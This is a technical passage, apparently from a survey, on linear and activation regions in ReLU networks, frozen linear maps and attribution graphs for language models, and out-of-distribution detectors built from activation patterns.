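### Which layer to start from

So far the regions have divided the input space. We can also treat a hidden layer's activations as the input and divide that layer's space according to the later neurons, as Black and colleagues did with InceptionV1.

Call the toy network's first-layer activations h1, h2 and h3. Only one neuron comes after them, and it switches on the flat plane h1 + h2 − h3 = 0.5. The ten activation regions of the input space become two, and the bent boundary becomes straight, because the first layer caused the bends. The inputs (0.3, 0.4) and (2, −0.5) now share a region, in which

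g = h1 + h2 − h3 − 0.5.

In the input space, the output has different formulas at the two inputs, x1 + x2 − 0.5 at the first and 0.5 − x2 at the second. A small increase in x1 raises the output for the first input but not for the second. Both descriptions are correct, but the one that starts from the hidden layer doesn't explain how h1, h2 and h3 depend on the input.

The later the layer we start from, the fewer regions we get. From the last hidden layer onwards, the network is affine, so a single region covers all inputs and explains nothing about the earlier layers. A small number of regions therefore means little unless we know how much of the network they describe. One region of a hidden space can also correspond to several separate pieces of the input space. In the folding network from the previous section, the last neuron is off both below x = 0.25 and above x = 0.75. If a network folds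 its inputs in a meaningful way, grouping these pieces is an advantage, because the later layers treat the inputs in them alike.

Hidden spaces also contain points that no input can reach. For example, the activations (0, 0, 1) would require x1 and x2 to add up to 2 without either being positive. Regions made up only of such points don't affect the network's behaviour, so random points in a hidden space are a poor control for real activations.

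Region density also depends on how neurons are scaled when it is computed from distances between hidden activations. The inputs (0.3, −1) and (0.7, −1) have first-layer activations 0.4 apart, with one boundary between them, so the region density is 2.5. The inputs (−1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.7) give the same density. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function and all activation patterns unchanged, but the first density falls to 0.25 while the second remains 2.5. The densities that Black and colleagues compared within and between classes have this weakness, since they divided by distances between hidden activations. One could test whether it matters by rescaling every neuron to the same typical activation and repeating the comparison. Densities in the input space don't change under such rescaling.

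### Networks trained from different seeds

Networks trained from different random seeds, which set their starting weights, usually give similar outputs. The theorems above don't settle whether their regions are also similar, because those theorems concern functions that are exactly equal. For example, two networks could approximate x² between 0 and 1 with straight pieces, one with joints at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the other with joints at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Their outputs would never differ by more than 0.0025, but they would have no boundary in common.

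No published study seems to have compared linear regions across seeds. The closest evidence, which is mixed, concerns neurons and layers. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) matched groups of ReLU neurons in the same layer of networks trained from different seeds, and found almost no similarity in deep networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two copies of the language model BERT. By one measure, changing the seed altered a layer more than moving several layers up or down within one network, but by another, layer 7 of one copy was more like layer 7 of the other than like layer 4 or 10 of the same copy. Grigsby and colleagues mention work suggesting that networks trained from different seeds may have similar weights once their neurons are reordered.

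Average properties of the boundaries can be reproducible. In Özkan and Hirsch's breast-cancer experiments, training increased the number of boundaries between classes in every run, but this doesn't show whether the individual boundaries were in the same places.

A direct test would follow the same segments between real inputs in several trained networks and compare where the outputs bend and by how much. Comparing Hamming distances would be easier but could mislead, because in wide random layers these distances mostly reflect the angles between inputs, so even two untrained networks would agree closely. Any test therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

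Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to treat the position of a single boundary as a fact about one trained network. The objection that regions depend on the choice of basis fails for linear regions, and it is weak for activation regions in the input space as long as the output changes slope at nearly all their boundaries. It does hold for unweighted Hamming distances and for densities in a hidden layer, because we can change both at will without altering the function.

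## Networks without exact linear regions

A ReLU network has linear regions because it only adds, multiplies by fixed weights, and switches neurons on and off. Most current language models also use smooth functions and multiply together quantities that depend on the input, so they have no exact linear regions. Explaining them in a similar way requires a substitute for those regions.

### Where linearity breaks down

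A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each one as a vector called an embedding. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately.

The feed-forward layers usually have a smooth activation function, such as

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. No stretch of it is exactly straight. GELU has a similar shape. SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by another weighted sum. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports that Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, Gemma 3 uses GELU and Qwen 3 uses Swish.

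Attention would rule out linear regions even without these functions. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and others. It computes the weights by taking dot products between vectors from pairs of positions and passing the resulting scores through a softmax. The weights and the vectors they multiply both depend on the input, and the product of two such quantities is generally not affine. For example, x1 · x2 is not affine on any region of the plane.

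Normalisation, which keeps activations at a stable size, also has no exact linear regions. Its simplest form divides each vector by its length, which puts all vectors on a sphere. An affine function maps a straight segment to another straight segment or a point, but a sphere contains no straight segments.

Using ReLU in the feed-forward layers gives each of those layers exact linear regions in its own input space, but it doesn't give the whole model linear regions. Meta's OPT models of 2022 use ReLU, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models of 2024 use squared ReLU, max(0, z)². Squared ReLU keeps the exact on/off boundary, but the layer's function inside each region is quadratic. The slope of squared ReLU is also zero at the boundary, so the output has no sharp bend there. Measuring the sizes of the bends, which works well for ordinary ReLU networks, would therefore find nothing.

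### Probabilities instead of on/off states

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend regions to smooth activations. ReLU chooses the larger of two formulas, 0 and z. We can write its output as t · z, where t is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat this choice as a guess about which of two overlapping clouds of points the input came from. ReLU commits to the likelier cloud. The soft version sets t to the probability of the "on" cloud, which is

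t = e^z / (e^0 + e^z) = sigmoid(z).

The output is then z · sigmoid(z), the Swish function above. More generally, they choose t to maximise

β · t · z + (1 − β) · H(t),

where H(t) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the choice and β lies between 0 and 1. The solution is t = sigmoid(βz/(1 − β)). At β = 0.5 this is the soft version, and as β approaches 1 it becomes ReLU. As β approaches 0, t approaches one half everywhere and the neuron becomes linear. GELU is very close to the case where β/(1 − β) is 1.7.

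Soft states contain information that on/off states discard. A ReLU neuron is on whether its total is 0.01 or 10, but the soft state is about 0.5 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. Their disadvantage is that every input belongs partly to every region.

Suppose the toy network's first layer had soft states. At (0.3, 0.4) its totals are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.3, so its neurons have probabilities of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.43 of being on. If we treat the neurons as independent, the most likely of the eight first-layer patterns, 110, has a probability of only 20 percent. The pattern 001, which no input to the original network can produce, has a probability of 7 percent. If the totals were ten times as large, 110 would have a probability of 89 percent. Soft regions therefore resemble ordinary ones only when most neurons are far from switching, and with thousands of neurons even small uncertainties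 about each one add up.

Black and colleagues suggest that "soft" regions could extend their approach to GELU and Swish. For GPT2-small, which uses GELU, they used only on/off states, but these can hide which neurons matter. An "off" neuron with a total input of −0.75 outputs −0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.15 output of an "on" neuron with a total input of 0.25.

### The regions of one feed-forward layer

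Another option is to describe only part of the model, such as a single ReLU feed-forward layer. The layer's regions divide the space of one token's vector at that point in the model. Their boundaries are flat, and each region has an exact linear map. This partial description can be enough for some practical tasks, such as detecting toxic text.

It doesn't cover attention or the other layers, though, and it doesn't solve the problem of having too many regions. A feed-forward layer in GPT2-small has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. If it used ReLU, the formula for one hidden layer would give more than 10^748 regions.

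The description also changes if we start one step earlier, before normalisation. Suppose a neuron with weights w and bias b receives x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x. It is on when

w · x + b · |x| > 0.

The boundary is still a hyperplane if b is zero, and part of a cone otherwise. Many open language models have no biases, so their boundaries could stay flat after this step, but the layer's output would no longer be affine between them.

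### A linear map for one prompt

Golden's method covers the whole model but gives up the region. It relies on the fact that every operation in these models has the form A(x) · x, in which a matrix that depends on the input multiplies the input. For a given prompt, the method records the value of A(x) at each step and holds it fixed:

- In Swish, it freezes sigmoid(z) and lets z vary. In SwiGLU, it freezes the whole Swish term and lets the other weighted sum vary.
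- In attention, it freezes the weights and lets the vectors they multiply vary.
- In normalisation, it freezes the divisor.

This leaves a chain of matrix multiplications, like the masked product for a ReLU network but with other numbers in place of the zeros and ones. The chain gives one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and summing the results gives the output embedding, from which the model predicts the next token. There is no offset because the method requires layers without biases.

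Software computes the matrices as derivatives while treating the frozen quantities as constants. Golden calls the result the "detached" Jacobian. Computing it requires no training and took about ten seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B.

Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10^−6 in single precision and 10^−3 in half precision. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10^−13 in double precision for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

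The tiny errors confirm that the code works, but they aren't evidence that the models are nearly linear. The frozen quantities are the ones the model computed for that prompt, so the algebra guarantees a match apart from rounding.

### What the singular vectors showed

Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Golden summarised these matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts. Each part measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies this by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Golden looked for the tokens that best match these two directions, which are called singular vectors.

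The main example was the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", for which Llama 3.2 3B's most likely next word was "most". The strongest output directions matched plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", the words from early layers were unintelligible, but by layer 25 many were about bridges and highways.

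Some of this follows from the construction, because the matrices' outputs add up to the vector that the model turns into its prediction. A part that contributes most of that vector must have an output direction close to it. The related words are more interesting, but comparing them with those from a model with random weights would help to show how much they depend on training.

Golden also found that each matrix usually had one singular value much larger than the rest. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation.

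A low stable rank doesn't by itself show that a matrix's weak components can be ignored. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01. If a token's embedding is almost at right angles to the strongest input direction, the hundred weak components can still produce most of the output. One could test this directly by removing the weak components and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

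### Why one exact output is not enough

A matrix that reproduces a single output is easy to find. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|² maps x to y exactly, whatever the network does on other inputs. A frozen map is more informative because it is built from the model's own steps, but it still depends on what we choose to freeze.

The function x1 · x2 equals 6 at the point (2, 3). If we freeze x1 at 2, we get a linear map with coefficients (0, 2), which attributes the whole output to x2. If we freeze x2 at 3, the coefficients are (3, 0), which attribute it all to x1. Both maps give exactly 6 at this point. The true derivatives are (3, 2), and multiplying them by the inputs gives 12, which is why the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce outputs. At the nearby point (2.1, 3.1), the function equals 6.51, but the frozen maps give 6.2 and 6.3.

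We face the same choice with SwiGLU, since we could freeze the second weighted sum and let part of the Swish term vary. We have no such choice in a true linear region, because only one affine function can match the network throughout a region with positive volume.

Golden's first version describes the models as "locally linear". The revised version calls them "pointwise" linear and states that the detached Jacobian becomes extremely different a short distance from the input. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because real prompts contain only the embeddings of actual tokens. This reasonably answers worries about tiny changes in an embedding. But replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" changes the gates, attention weights and divisors, so we need a new map and can't use the frozen one to work out what the model would have predicted for the other prompt.

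### Frozen nonlinearities in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use similar freezing to study how features affect one another inside a model. Their method, developed at Anthropic, produces an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of the feed-forward layers using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
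2. Run the model on the prompt. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors, and replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features. Add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so that the output stays exactly the same.
3. Calculate how much each active feature, token and error contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence.

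Before its threshold applies, the total input to a feature is

a1 · w1 + a2 · w2 + …,

where each a is the activation of an earlier feature and each w is a connection weight that stays fixed for this prompt. Tokens and errors add similar terms. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this kind of linearity, which requires no approximation of the nonlinear functions.

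A feature switches on only when its total input exceeds a threshold, so with attention and normalisation frozen, the replacement model is piecewise linear and has linear regions. As long as the same features stay active, a change in one has exactly linear effects on the others. These regions belong to the replacement model, and the original model might respond differently to the same change.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handled the last digit and others handled the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, which is consistent with the graph. Across 20 prompts in a smaller, 18-layer model, one feature's predicted influence on another had a rank correlation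 of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

Some successful interventions are weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both calculations use the same weights. A stronger test is whether effects continue as predicted through further features, and there the results were weaker. One layer after a change, the replacement and the original model responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. On a test set that excluded the easiest predictions, the replacement using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, without error corrections or freezing, predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the cases.

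The error terms can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens was error, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when a feature's suppression caused the answer.

With attention frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". An attention score multiplies vectors from two positions, so we have to attribute it to pairs of features rather than single ones. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen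 and colleagues (2025) explain attention this way and add the results to attribution graphs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) instead look for the signals that cause attention between two tokens, using a single run of the model and no replacement model.

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, but its connections that bypass attention have the same weights for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use these weights for a more general explanation and found that many of the largest ones link features that never seem to be active together. Most of the connections made sense when they considered only features involved in two-digit addition, but were much harder to understand for text in general.

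## Detecting unusual inputs from activation patterns

Linear regions can help detect unusual inputs even if they don't explain what the network is doing. If a new input produces an activation pattern unlike any in the training data, the network may be extrapolating, which gives us some reason to distrust its output. Several groups have tried to use on/off states to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and their detectors don't require an interpretation of the region. But on/off states are only worth using if they improve detection beyond what is possible with the activations themselves or the network's output probabilities, and few studies have tested this directly.

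### Why exact matching fails

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one or more layers, run normal data through the network, and store the activation patterns.
2. Choose a distance, usually the Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern.
3. Measure this distance for other normal inputs and set a threshold that most of them stay below.
4. Flag any new input whose distance exceeds the threshold.

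Suppose we store the patterns 1100, 1101 and 1111, which the toy network produces for (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.6). The input (0.7, −0.2) has pattern 1001, which differs from the closest stored pattern, 1101, in one neuron. The input (−1, −1) has pattern 0000, which differs from the closest, 1100, in two. If we tolerate one difference, the detector accepts (0.7, −0.2) and flags (−1, −1), but if we tolerate none, it flags both.

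In a large network, a detector that flags every activation pattern not seen in training will flag almost every input. He and colleagues found a redundancy ratio close to zero in several convolutional networks, so nearly every image had its own region. A new image of the same kind will almost certainly have its own region too. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) likewise report in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* that the vast majority of test inputs to deep networks produce patterns that no training example produced. A working detector therefore has to monitor fewer neurons, tolerate some differences between patterns, or measure how much training data lies nearby.

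### Tolerating a few differences

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor for uses such as automated driving. For each class, it stores the activation patterns of all correctly classified training images at one late layer, plus every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of them. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises a warning if the image's pattern is not in that class's set. With 40 neurons and a tolerance of two, each training pattern has 820 others within that distance. The monitor stores each set in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure that in practice handles up to about 200 neurons.

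Cheng and colleagues monitored a layer of 40 neurons in an MNIST classifier. In a traffic-sign classifier, they monitored only the stop-sign class and only the quarter of an 84-neuron layer that mattered most for the output. They then ran the monitors on ordinary validation images:

| Data | Differences tolerated | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
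| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Even with only 21 neurons, exact matching flagged a third of the normal stop signs. With more tolerance, flagged images were more likely to be misclassified, but the monitor missed more errors. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19 percent of the images, so the monitor caught about 69 percent of its errors with exact matching and 16 percent with a tolerance of two. The stop-sign results are less certain because their percentages fit a sample of 240 images. If that is the sample size, the last row describes 11 flagged images, 6 of them misclassified.

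As Cheng and colleagues stress, when the monitor reports an unseen pattern, the pattern really is unseen, but it need not come from an unusual input. The experiment used no unusual inputs and didn't compare the monitor with simply flagging images to which the network assigns a low probability.

Later monitors kept more information about each neuron. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits to record the interval that contains a neuron's value. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If we number four intervals 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one.

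### Finding the nearest pattern

*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) extended pattern matching to convolutional layers. These layers have too many neurons to store every state, so the method reduces each channel (the neurons that apply the same weights at different positions) to its maximum or average value. It sets the channel's bit to 1 if this value exceeds a chosen percentile. The bits therefore show which channels respond most strongly, not which side of a ReLU boundary the input is on. The method combines the distances from several layers to decide whether the input is unusual.

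The method was tested on 308 combinations of three datasets: one for training the classifier, one supplying unusual images for tuning the detector, and one supplying different unusual images for testing it. This design is sensible because a detector tuned and tested on the same kind of unusual image can look much better than it is.

The table shows average AUC for the image classifier VGG-16. ODIN uses the network's output probabilities after slightly altering the input. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from the average for each class, taking their spread into account. The last column is for a detector that doesn't use the classifier, only the distance from an image to the nearest training image.

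| Training data | Binary patterns | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.984 | 0.888 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.887 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.682 | 0.781 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.668 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.749 | 0.843 | 0.492 |
| Average | 0.914 | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.796 |

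Binary patterns had the best average, but on the first four datasets they did about as well as comparing raw images. Their advantage over raw-image comparison comes entirely from STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, binary patterns averaged 0.857 and ODIN averaged 0.856.

The method is fast, taking 8 milliseconds per image in VGG-16 compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis method, but it is hard to configure. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, found no single layer or setting that worked best everywhere. In one layer of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, raising the percentile from 30 to 90 lowered accuracy from 83 to 64 percent when the unusual images were MNIST digits, but raised it from 67 to 79 percent when they were random noise. The best setting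 therefore depends on the kind of unusual input, which we usually don't know in advance.

The comparison also leaves out the most useful control, a nearest-neighbour search on the real-valued activations of the same layers. Since Hamming distances in a wide random layer mostly reflect the angles between its inputs, a pattern detector could work well just by approximating such a search.

### Counting training data nearby

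Ji and colleagues consider all the training examples near an input, not just the nearest one. They give each pattern p a share P(p) of the training data, where an example whose pattern is at Hamming distance H from p contributes in proportion to

exp(−H²/(2ρ²)).

The width ρ controls how quickly distant examples stop mattering. An input's unreliability is then the weighted error rate of the surrounding training examples plus

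(1/P(p)) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. An input scores as unreliable if little training data lies nearby or if the network got much of that data wrong.

Ji and colleagues prove that this sum is an upper bound on a smoothed version of the expected error, but the bound is too loose to use as an error estimate. An error rate can't exceed 1, and with 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds 1 unless a single pattern has more than 0.6 percent of the total. A share that large is very unlikely when the method spreads the total over every conceivable pattern. In practice, the sum is only useful for ranking inputs by reliability.

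For deep networks, they used only the last ReLU layer, so each of their "regions" may contain many linear regions of the full network. The table shows AUC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its output probabilities over the classes. Cluster distance is the distance from an input's activations to the nearest cluster of training activations.

| Unusual images | Network | Pattern density | Entropy | Cluster distance |
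|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 0.862 | 0.822 | 0.867 |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| House numbers | ResNet50 | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.892 |

Pattern density beat entropy each time, and Ji and colleagues chose its settings without using any unusual images. It was slightly worse than cluster distance, which uses real-valued activations, on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on house numbers. Cluster distance did worse when the classifier had been trained on CIFAR-100. Entropy was slightly better on average than pattern density at predicting which ordinary test images the network would misclassify, and it takes much less computation.

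### Adding magnitudes

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, argue that on/off states discard useful detail. Their method describes each neuron by

sigmoid(α · activation · gradient),

where the gradient shows how strongly the neuron affects the network's confidence, and α sets the steepness of the sigmoid. It records how often each neuron takes each value on training data. A new input gets a low score if many of its neurons take rare values.

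Liu and colleagues tested how much the gradient helps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They set the detector to accept 95 percent of normal images and used photographs of plants and animals from another collection as the unusual ones. With activations alone, the detector wrongly accepted 35.7 percent of the unusual images. Multiplying the activations by the gradients, which measures each neuron's contribution to the output, reduced this to 16.6 percent.

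They didn't test on/off states directly, but another of their experiments comes close. At α = 1,000, the sigmoid is so steep that it probably turns most values into nearly 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, raising α from 100 to 1,000 reduced AUC from 0.932 to 0.547, little better than guessing. Activation patterns could still be useful, because this method examines each neuron separately and ignores the combination of states, which is what makes a pattern unusual. Most neurons are probably in both states at some point during training, so neither state looks unusual by itself.

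The most direct comparison comes from Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their method has three steps:

1. For each convolutional channel, record the fraction of positions where it is on, along with its minimum and maximum values. Also record the activations of the layer just before the output.
2. Divide the training images of each class into clusters with similar on-fractions. For each cluster, store the range of every recorded quantity. Together these ranges form a box.
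3. For a new image, count how many quantities fall outside their ranges, using the box of the predicted class that gives the lowest count.

They then built the boxes from one kind of quantity at a time. "Near" images come from similar collections of photographs, while "far" images include digits, house numbers and textures. The results are AUC:

| Quantity | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
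|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Minimum | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Maximum | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| Layer before the output | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| All together | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |

On/off states can help detect unusual inputs. For far images on CIFAR-10, the fraction of positions where a channel is on worked better than any other quantity, and even better than all of them together, but it was the worst for near images on CIFAR-100. This fraction only summarizes the activation pattern, since it doesn't record which positions are on.

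Yahiaoui and colleagues also applied the method to two vision transformers, using only the last block's output values and no on/off states. The method's lead over others on near images was clearest on these transformers, with AUCs of 0.823 and 0.830, compared with 0.801 and 0.790, respectively, for the best competing methods. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from the boxes rather than from region boundaries.

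### How the detectors rank

Both papers report results on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unusual images, and give the same scores for the older methods, so their results can be combined in one table. The table shows AUC for far images. VIM combines activations with output scores, and SCALE rescales activations before computing the output scores. The boxes result is for a version that averages the counts over all classes, weighted by the network's output probabilities.

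| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours in activations | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 |
| VIM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 |
| SCALE | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.945 | 0.887 | 0.951 |

The two newer activation-based methods lead on the CIFAR datasets, and SCALE leads on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues tuned their method on the benchmark's validation data, while Yahiaoui and colleagues did not, so the small differences between the two methods are little evidence that either is better. Some failures don't show in the averages. On CIFAR-100, neuron activation coverage had an AUC of only 0.731 for photographs of places, compared with 0.794 for nearest neighbours.

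Near images are harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the bounding boxes reached an AUC of 0.800, slightly below the 0.803 from the highest output probability alone. On ImageNet they reached 0.786, behind SCALE's 0.814. Weighting the boxes by output probabilities raised the AUC for far images on ImageNet from 0.918 to 0.951. Internal states and output scores apparently carry partly different information, so it makes sense to combine them.

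The detectors with benchmark results in this section use one layer, a few channels, or summaries of many neurons, and none stores the linear regions of a whole network. This is probably necessary, because a network's full activation pattern is nearly unique to its input. But it means that a detector's success is only weak evidence that linear regions can serve as units of explanation.

### Toxic text and the missing baseline

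Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, summarise each feed-forward layer of a language model with seven numbers. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across a text's tokens, of how many neurons are on. The other three describe how far the tokens are from the nearest region boundary, which depends on magnitudes as well as on/off states. The models they used, Llama 2 and Mistral, have smooth gates, so only the signs define the regions here.

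For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this gives 224 numbers per text. A linear classifier trained on them separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUC of 0.992, while the best of six existing toxicity detectors reached 0.821. A different classifier reached about 0.95 using only the first three layers, and took 5 milliseconds per text.

The comparison gave Balestriero and colleagues' classifier an advantage because they trained it on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test examples, while the other detectors were ready-made. They had also created many of the toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random place in an ordinary passage, so a classifier could learn to recognise the sudden change of subject instead of the toxicity. Inserting harmless sentences into other passages would test this.

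They also report an AUC of 0.999 on an established collection of Wikipedia comments, above the 0.989 of the best entry in a public competition. These comments contain no inserted sentences, so the seven numbers do carry information about toxicity. But they don't compare their classifier with one trained on the raw activations of the same layers, so we can't tell whether the regions contributed anything. The task is also easier than detecting unusual inputs in general, because the classifier learns from labelled examples of what it should find.

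### Far from the data

A detector that checks only on/off patterns can miss inputs that lie very far from familiar ones. Suppose we turn the toy network into a classifier in which the score for class A is g and the score for class B is always 0.25. At (4, −2) the pattern is 1011 and g is 2.5, so softmax gives class A a probability of 90 percent. At (20, −10) the pattern is still 1011, but g is 10.5 and the probability is 99.996 percent. A detector that has stored the pattern of (4, −2) will accept (20, −10) and even (20000, −10000), which has the same pattern.

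Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this is typical. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The argument is short:

1. The network has finitely many activation regions, and the ray from the origin through x can enter each only once, so after some point it stays in one region forever.
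2. In that region, each class score is a constant plus α times a slope.
3. If one slope is larger than all the others, the gap between that class and the rest grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same coefficients in the region's local linear map. The toy classifier violates this condition along the diagonal. From (1, 1) outward along this ray, g stays at 0.5 and class A's probability at 56 percent. Hein and colleagues consider such exceptions very unlikely in a normally trained network.

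Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network gave one class a probability of 99.9 percent. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images because their pixel values have an upper limit. But when they clipped the multiplied values to the valid range, at least 98.7 percent of the images still got a probability above 95 percent. A factor of 28 would push about 96 percent of the pixel values to the maximum, so the house-number network was often nearly certain about an almost blank image.

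Therefore, neither high confidence nor a familiar pattern is evidence that an input is close to the data. A detector can still use the pattern to identify a distant input if the input lies in an unbounded region whose pattern is far, in Hamming distance, from every training pattern. But moving further away within that region doesn't change the pattern. Similarly, when Black and colleagues scaled up activations, the predicted class kept changing where boundaries were sparse. Detectors that store ranges of activation values can detect changes within a region, unless they first rescale the activations to a fixed length.

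One can also change the classifier. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence as much as possible. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this lowered the average confidence on new altered noise from 100 to 11 percent and on images of house numbers from 80 to 26 percent. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training data much more closely, the average confidence stayed at 76 percent. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this keeps confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data.

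Adversarial examples are very close to real images, so this blind spot shouldn't affect them. The thesis *Cracking open the black box* reports that the geometry of the regions contains signals that distinguish original images from adversarial ones. This is plausible, since an attack has to change the network's output while moving the input only a small distance, but these signals would again need to be compared with the activations.

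### Unusual reasons

Unusual inputs can be harmless and ordinary-looking ones can be a problem, so mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a network produces for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, proposed the idea in 2022. The method first identifies the internal computation that produces the network's answers on a set of trusted examples. It then flags any new answer that a different computation produces, even if the answer looks normal.

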